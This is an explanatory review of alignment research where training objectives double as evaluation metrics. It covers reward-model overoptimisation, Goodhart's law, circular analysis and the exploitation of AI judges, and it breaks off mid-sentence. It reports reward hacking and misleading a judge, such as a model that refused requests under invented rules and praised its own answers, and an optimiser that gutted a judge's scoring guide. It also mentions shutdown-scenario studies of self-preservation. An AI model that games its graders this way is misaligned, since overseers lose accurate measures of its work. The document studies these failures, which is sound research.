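# Alignment research results where the training objective is the evaluation metric

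## Why a score that was optimised is weak evidence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the work consists of building methods, such as a training procedure to make a language model more honest or a detector to catch it lying, and then measuring how well they work. Researchers develop most of these methods through optimisation, in which a computer adjusts many numbers, or a researcher tries many versions and keeps the best, to make some quantity as high or as low as possible. That quantity is the training objective. The evaluation metric is the quantity that researchers report as evidence that the method works. Often the two are the same, or nearly so, and a good result then partly reflects how much optimisation went into the metric.

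Neither quantity is usually what people care about. Researchers can't measure helpfulness directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

Training language models from feedback usually involves several proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a recipe in which a model already trained to predict text first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer, and gives any answer a score. Developers can use the score for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely, or for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps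 the one with the highest score. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare answers, can replace the reward model.

The reward model is a proxy for the labellers who made the comparisons, and they are a proxy for everyone who will later use the system. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert says the whole approach rests on the hope that preferences collected from labellers in a controlled setting match what users want.

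### Four overlaps between objective and metric

Training and evaluation overlap most directly when they use the same metric on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points into two groups, even if both groups come from the same distribution. A classifier that scores perfectly on its training examples may therefore have learned nothing that applies to new ones.

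Researchers normally guard against this by reporting the same metric on held-out data, a part of the collection that nobody uses to train the method or to choose between versions of it. A good score there means that the method learned something that carries over to new examples from the same source. But these examples are in-distribution, so they share the source's biases. If the people who labelled the collection liked long answers, the held-out labels favour long answers too. Exposing such a bias requires out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source.

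When a model learns from grades, its training and evaluation can overlap by using the same grader. Suppose a developer trains a language model against a reward model, then gives it new questions and reports the reward model's scores for its answers. Although the questions and answers are new, the reward model still has the blind spots it had during training.

A test set can also lose its independence without anyone training on it. If a team keeps changing its method in response to test scores, after enough rounds it has in effect selected the method on the test set. Hiding the test examples does not prevent this, because the later versions still depend on the earlier scores, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated, adaptive use of a holdout set can easily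 lead to overfitting to it.

### Overfitting and proxy error

A method overfits when it learns patterns that occur only by chance in its training examples. It then scores higher on those examples than on held-out data, which is how overfitting can be detected.

Proxy error does not create a gap between training and held-out scores. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained only on examples where the longer answer was better. It learns to always score longer answers higher, and a language model trained against it keeps adding words past the point where they help. The language model's answers to new questions will score just as highly, because the held-out score measures the same wrong thing. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare fragments of text that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true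 goal stops improving or gets worse.

Gao and colleagues note that one can treat overfitting as a special kind of proxy failure, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. In practice, fresh examples are enough to expose overfitting, but other proxy errors show up only with a different scoring instrument. A check counts as independent here if it shares neither data nor scoring instrument with the optimisation, and if nobody used its results to select anything.

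### How much of a high score is error

A small model puts numbers on this. Let V be a method's true value, X the error of measurement, and U = V + X the score that the researcher sees. Measure everything from the average method, so that V and X both have mean zero, and let both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, independently of each other. The expected true value of a method with score u is then

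E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For normal variables the best guess of V from U is a straight line with slope cov(V, U)/var(U), and since X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is simply var(V).

When true quality and measurement error have equal variances, the slope is one half. A method that scores 10 points above the average is then, in expectation, only 5 points better than average, and the other 5 points are error. This happens even when nobody cheats. The measurement is unbiased for any method the researcher picks in advance, but the methods at the top of the table tend to be ones whose scores were raised by error.

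A winning score is most misleading when the methods do not differ at all. If 150 methods each have a true score of 50, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 2, the winner will score about 55.3 on average, because the largest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the centre. A fresh test of the winner would return 50 on average, because var(V) is zero and the whole gain was error. Even the best of ten such methods would average about 53. If the methods really did differ, with true scores spread around 50 by a standard deviation of 6, the slope would be 36/40, and nine tenths of the winner's lead would survive the retest. How far to discount a winning score therefore depends on how much the candidates truly differ, which a results table seldom shows.

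The excess is often smaller on actual test sets than in the example above. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured it for their own software, a tool that tries many prediction models on a table of data and keeps the one that scores best on the test set. A standard upper bound for the excess, the standard deviation times √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gives 6.3 points in the example and 1.30 points of accuracy for their tool. They measured 0.27 points. Part of the difference arises because they compared the winner with an already well-chosen candidate rather than the average one. The rest arises because all candidates were scored on the same test rows, so an easy set of rows raises every score together and gives no candidate an edge. Even so, the excess was larger than the tool's median lead over its better competitor, which was only 0.10 points. When Zhang and Zhao made the choice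 on separate validation data, changing nothing else, the tool's share of wins fell from 37.5% to 32.7%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found a similarly mild effect in a larger study, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and chose the training settings using either validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark, but only mildly compared with the ordinary variation between data splits. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as all of them were tuned on the test set. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is still unfair.

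The problem looks worse for searches over prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran automatic searches for better prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the data used to select it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value, though not all of that gap is estimation error, because the reference assumes a softer selection rule. The winner's score agreed with the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 40 of 44 comparisons under the best of four conditions, but in only 15 under the worst.

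Evidence on long-running public benchmarks is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that scores on the reused test sets in Kaggle competitions were frequently higher than scores on test sets the organisers used only once. A later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, cited by Allouah and Duchi, found little sign of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers react only to clear improvements on the current record, which reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because there are more records to break. They simulated a cheating developer on four language-model benchmarks. When the benchmark published task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the developer ranked first on the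 reused test set but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When it published only new overall records, this happened in just under half of trials. The attack took thousands of submissions, which AI agents can now make, but whether ordinary development ever comes close to it is an open question.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, where he said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. It is now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

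Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the model above, where selecting for a high score also selects for error. They call it unavoidable with any inexact metric. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the ever longer answers. Causal Goodhart covers interventions that change the measure without changing the goal, such as a teacher altering grades without teaching students anything more. In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims exploits the choice of metric.

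The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart is not a case of Goodhart's law. When noise is the only fault in a measure, a higher score still means a higher expected value, and the measure is no worse at the top of its range than in the middle. This justifies choosing the method with the highest score, but it does not justify quoting that score as the size of an improvement, which published results usually do.

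The reassurance also depends on the error being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long tails make the law more likely to apply. If huge errors are rare, an extreme score almost has to include some real value, but if they are fairly common, an extreme score is more likely to come from one huge error.

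*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a related result for the model U = V + X, assuming that V and X are independent. A reviewer there objected that this assumption is implausible, since people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different circumstances. The objection applies equally to the arithmetic above, which is best read as the mild case. Experiments by Gao and colleagues support the same point. Under the normal model the true value could only rise with the score, but in their experiments it rose and then fell.

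### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute well before alignment researchers did. Kriegeskorte and colleagues use the term circular analysis, or double dipping, for cases where researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and to analyse it, and the choice can influence the result. They examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%.

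Their demonstration shows that holding out test data does not prevent inflated scores if those data have already influenced the analysis. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgement tasks. The analysts used all the recordings to select small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently between conditions. They then divided the recordings into a training half and a test half, and had a simple classifier guess the kind of object and the task from the brain activity. Accuracy exceeded 90% for both, where guessing gives 50%. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When the analysts selected the volumes without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. For the kind of object, it fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The task result was an artefact and the object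 result was real but overstated, which nobody could have told from the original scores.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's argument may not depend on the distorted figure. Circular analysis has persisted. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) defines circularity more broadly, as presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that it affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

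Alignment researchers have since taken up the concept. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, studied language models in staged scenarios. The team typically saw no misbehaviour at first and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher does this with a scenario in which the model faces shutdown, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop is weak evidence that the model wants to preserve itself, because the researcher tuned the scenario with the threat in place, and almost any change to a tuned scenario will bring the rate back down towards normal. To limit the problem, the team tested each modification on randomly drawn versions of the scenario and randomly drawn models. They think this protects their comparisons between factors, but they do not claim that it makes the scenarios representative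 of ordinary use.

### Where the overlap does no harm

Sometimes the metric is the goal itself. If the aim is to prove a stated theorem and a program checks every step, a proof that passes is valid, whether it was the first attempt or the best of a million. In the terms of the model, X is zero, so there is no error to select for. This holds only for what the program checks. It does not check whether the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind, and a claim about how often the same system will prove other theorems still has to be tested on theorems that played no part in its development.

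The overlap is also harmless when developers use a score to diagnose training. They often include a penalty in the objective for KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with. Lambert notes that researchers also watch this number closely during a run, because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. A reward that does not rise is useful too, because if training cannot improve even the quantity it targets, something in the set-up probably needs repair.

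## Reward-model scores after training against the reward model

When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the average reward usually rises throughout the run. Some of that rise is real improvement, and Gao and colleagues measured how much with an experiment that tracked the true reward alongside the one they were optimising.

### Fitting and optimising a reward model

To fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into ratings. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call it the canonical formulation. If r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

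P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one, and a lead of 2 points to an 88% chance. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model's answers averaged zero.

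Developers then optimise against these scores by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The usual measure of how hard they have pushed is the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the starting model's. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to return an answer that outscores a fraction u of the starting model's answers. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the answers best-of-n selects gives the formula for the divergence. The divergence grows slowly, from about 5.9 at 1,000 draws to about 10 at 60,000. Reinforcement learning can produce a much larger divergence because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. Its answers can end up very different from those the reward model was trained on.

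Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest reward score out of n, so the average score of the selected answers rises with n. This would happen even if the reward model scored answers at random, but the selected answers would be no better. Similarly, a rising reward during reinforcement learning mainly shows that the optimiser works.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality during training would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team always labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model,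 usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the rise and fall of the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how fast further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the other curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so their values are not comparable between the two formulas. They warn that the second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

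They chose these formulas after trying several, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

In a hypothetical example of the curve's shape, the gold reward has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the proxy's own score follows the same formula with β = 0.05. Gao and colleagues also found a much lower β for actual proxy scores, although the formula fits those scores less well.

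| Answers drawn (n) | d | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.14 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 | 3.20 |

In this example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2 and has fallen by a quarter at d = 3, while the proxy reward keeps rising. After 24 million draws, the selected answer would be no better than the starting model's average, but the proxy overstates the improvement long before that. The gold curve is quite flat near its peak, so drawing between 10 and 1,000 answers achieves at least 83% of the possible gain, even as the proxy reward nearly doubles over that range.

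In the real experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less because it started out better. It did not exploit the proxy sooner, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only two language model sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

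They could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. Whatever the method of fitting, the expected gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

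where σ is the spread of quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. When K is small, the lack of optimisation limits the gain. When K exceeds the logarithm, the data are the limit, and further optimisation cannot be relied on to help.

Aouad and colleagues tested how gold-score gains depend on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the fit explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. By that rule, repeating the gain from this 500-fold increase would take a total of more than a billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy about equally well and gives a total nearer 150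 million. Under either fit, extra data adds less and less protection. These gains were measured at the best stopping point, which the team found using the gold score, and a developer with only the proxy score could not have found it.

### Whether test accuracy predicts training results

Developers can test a reward model before they train against it, usually by measuring its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. If accuracy predicted how well a reward model works as a training target, developers could avoid the worst ones in advance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for a related idea, that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation, whether the error came from their size or their data.

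In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a proxy reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on one dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For every pair, they measured how much a language model's gold score rose when it was optimised against the proxy, as a share of the rise when it was optimised against the gold model itself. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm (1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none). But proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different results. For example, as n grew, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but clearly fell for nearly every proxy with another.

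A reward model's accuracy has consistently predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 requests, most of them new and written by people, on which a reward model must pick the right answer out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the resulting test performance. They then trained a language model by PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good ones. Some of the top scorers hardly helped. These were built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of requests. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of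 a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself.

*RewardBench 2* is more informative about real performance than most gold-model studies, because most of its final tests have checkable answers. Its PPO scores are slightly inflated, since the team reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each set of runs. This probably has little effect on comparisons between reward models, because the team did the same for all of them.

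The two methods probably differ because best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting model would write anyway, while reinforcement learning changes the answers themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports three types of reward model that performed alike under best-of-n, two of which degraded quickly under PPO. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, comparisons of middling and poor answers were more useful. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that errors among the highest-quality answers are the main cause of overoptimisation, and that a reward model can rank the worst answers backwards without doing much harm.

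The choice of test pairs can matter more than expected. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs for reward models in mathematics. They summarised overoptimisation as γ, the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. For the invented curves above, up to d = 3, γ is 0.8. They measured γ for 14 public reward models and checked which tests predicted it.

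A design that paired human solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, as an existing benchmark does, explained about 3% of the variation in γ for one of the two language models. A design that compared three right answers with three wrong ones, all from a variety of models, explained 94%. One flaw in the first design was that the human solutions were much shorter than the machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well by detecting length or style. The best predictor of γ was not the best predictor of PPO results, and designs that explained around 90% of the variation in γ could predict PPO results less well than designs that explained less. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law.

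Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, question whether accuracy is the right thing to measure. They trained four language models by reinforcement learning against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true gain, as measured by a separate reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. That is much weaker than the correlation Wen and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, while these 13 also differed in many other ways.

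Shang and colleagues explain that reward errors do not all have the same effect. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the starting model writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on the correct rewards first makes the mediocre answer more likely, because it comes up often and its reward is above average. The best answer becomes rarer, and the model can keep favoring the mediocre one for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves the model directly toward the best one. The researchers prove this for a simplified type of model and adjust the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are unlikely to do harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them was also below 0.4.

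Newer reward models are often language models that give their verdict as text, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. The rewards they give can still rise while the trained model gets worse. *R-Align* (2026) reports on two such reward models with comparable benchmark scores. Rewards rose steadily under both, but with one of them the trained model's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

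*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reason before answering with ones that answer directly, using creative writing tasks. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained against the direct-answer models reached a higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Within one reasoning model's training run, the version with 79% accuracy was also a better training target than a later version with 82%. Reasoning may not be the cause of the worse results, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained with different methods.

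### Ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping

Different reward models may not all have the same exploitable errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-model experiment with five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

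With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, since one proxy that badly overrates an answer can pull up the mean. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, even with 12,500 draws. The ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

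In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel out, and optimisation then converges on whatever bias they share.

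An ensemble handles random errors well, such as the label flips in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, but has more difficulty with systematic bias among labellers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If the preference data caused this, five reward models trained on the same data would probably all do the same, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the scores were reliable.

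Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve it at any given KL distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Too strong a penalty also prevents some real gains. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of a similar constraint, and the weakest gave the highest gold scores.

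Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, and the proxy score doesn't show when. A stopping point also doesn't reliably carry over from one run to another. When Raychev and colleagues trained language models of different sizes against the same reasoning reward model, the largest peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial requests and safety tests. A developer who also uses the human judgements to decide when to stop needs a fresh set to measure the result.

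Developers can also collect new comparisons of the language model's current answers during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds would add β·d·log k to the final gold reward. They assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they did not test either assumption with repeated rounds. In their formula, the new rounds reduce only the erosion that β describes, not the part of the proxy score that was noise from the beginning.

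### The gold model is also a proxy

Most of this evidence relies on a gold model that is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They conclude that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The proxy and gold models may also make the same errors, which would hide some failures completely.

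Mathematics allows a direct test of whether a gold reward model can substitute for the truth, because the answers can be checked. Kim and colleagues calculated γ twice, once with a gold reward model and once with the actual correctness of the answers, and the 16 test designs ranked in nearly the same order both times. This is good evidence for the substitution, but under favourable conditions, because the team had chosen as gold the reward model that was best at picking correct solutions out of 64. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they replaced their gold model with another one, and when they used a GPT model to compare the answers.

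The evidence for this substitution is much weaker in creative writing. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of the held-out votes. People had written those stories, but the team then used the gold model to rate stories by heavily optimised language models. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the model's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. In two of the settings, the team also had a second, larger AI judge compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the story from the kind of training that the gold model had favoured in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm or refute the gold model's ranking. The second judge came from the same model family as the gold model, and the check involved no human readers.

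## Win rates awarded by the kind of AI judge used in training

An AI judge can grade the finished model as well as supply rewards during training. Researchers usually report its verdicts as a win rate, the share of requests on which the judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. A win rate of 50% means the judge rates the two models as equally good overall. Some teams instead report a win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes, so a model identical to its baseline could score 100%.

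AI judges can agree well with people on ordinary answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,920 answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had also graded. The experts and the judge agreed on 98.4% of the safety verdicts and 84.8% of the verdicts on whether a refusal offered the user a constructive alternative. But nobody had trained the graded models to score well with this judge, and a judge's agreement with people may no longer hold once it supplies the reward.

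If one judge supplies both the reward and the reported win rate, developers can also report a second judge's verdicts. But the second judge may belong to the same model family, have learned from the first, or simply make the same mistakes.

### A gold judge with the same weakness

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested AI judges with the same gold-model design that Gao and colleagues used for reward models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model that reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then received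 rewards for scores close to the gold judge's.

Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well on held-out answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9.

The team then used each judge's scores as the only reward for training three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On 1,000 new requests, the scores from the non-reasoning judges climbed to the maximum of 9 for most models, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Using larger judges delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

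With reasoning judges, the training judge's scores also came close to the maximum, but the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. This normally counts as success in a gold-model experiment, because the requests were new and the gold judge had not supplied any of the rewards.

The researchers found the problem by reading the answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and then praise its own response, and it did so consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the pattern.

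On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time in creative writing. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. The model won only 39.1% of the time on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs, won 86.2% of the time on the hard prompts and 90.8% in creative writing, again with text that misled the judge. The two Qwen models trained in the same way did not do as well on the benchmark.

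The Arena-Hard-V2 result doesn't show whether another developer's judge would have made the same mistake, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. The benchmark still seemed a reasonable outside check, since its requests, judge and format all differed from those in training. The trick that worked on a Qwen judge also worked on the two OpenAI models, although the Qwen judge had learned to reason like one of them. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without the gold judge's written reasoning, its agreement was almost unchanged, at 85.1. Models trained against that judge got high scores from it but not from the gold judge. Judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning may therefore have learned its weaknesses too.

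The problem becomes clear in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds a bias B to the familiar sum of true quality r and random noise ε:

J = r + B + ε

If two judges score the same answers, subtracting one score from the other cancels r and leaves an average difference of B₁ − B₂. Comparing the judges can therefore reveal only the part of the first judge's bias that the second doesn't share. If training increases both biases by 3 points and leaves quality unchanged, both judges' scores rise by 3 points.

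*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a sensible way to use a second judge. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the language model every 20 steps, and researchers watch whether the two score curves separate. A judge that always scores one point too high does no harm here, because the error shifts its whole curve by the same amount. But the curves will not separate if training exploits a weakness that both judges share.

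### Judges tuned to agree with people

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether a language model would learn to exploit it. In one comparison of two related judges on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three training runs, but the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

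Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar problem in commercial document review. An AI agent checked contract clauses, and a judge graded whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. Another language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimiser had made the agent begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of terms that the judge weighted heavily.

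Wahi also tuned a different judge, one that rated software code from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time. Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but the engineers had scored only the original 15 directories, and a language model tuned to match the engineers had scored the other 39. If the judge still agreed on 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 scores, or 41%. The 51.9% is probably a little too high, because it was the best result among six versions of the judge's instructions tried on the full set.

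In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced this judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program silently entered a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system therefore selected the broken version. Wahi's percentages are rough because they come from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases. But the mechanisms are clear enough, since Wahi traced each one to a specific change in the instructions.

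### A judge checked against hidden answers

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure how much a judge overstates progress. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each training problem and judge them itself, a form of self-play. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A program compared the model's answers with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

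After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge, kept fixed, also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control run, Zhou chose the preferred answers with the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed.

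Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer almost without reasoning. To see why this matters, let a be the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

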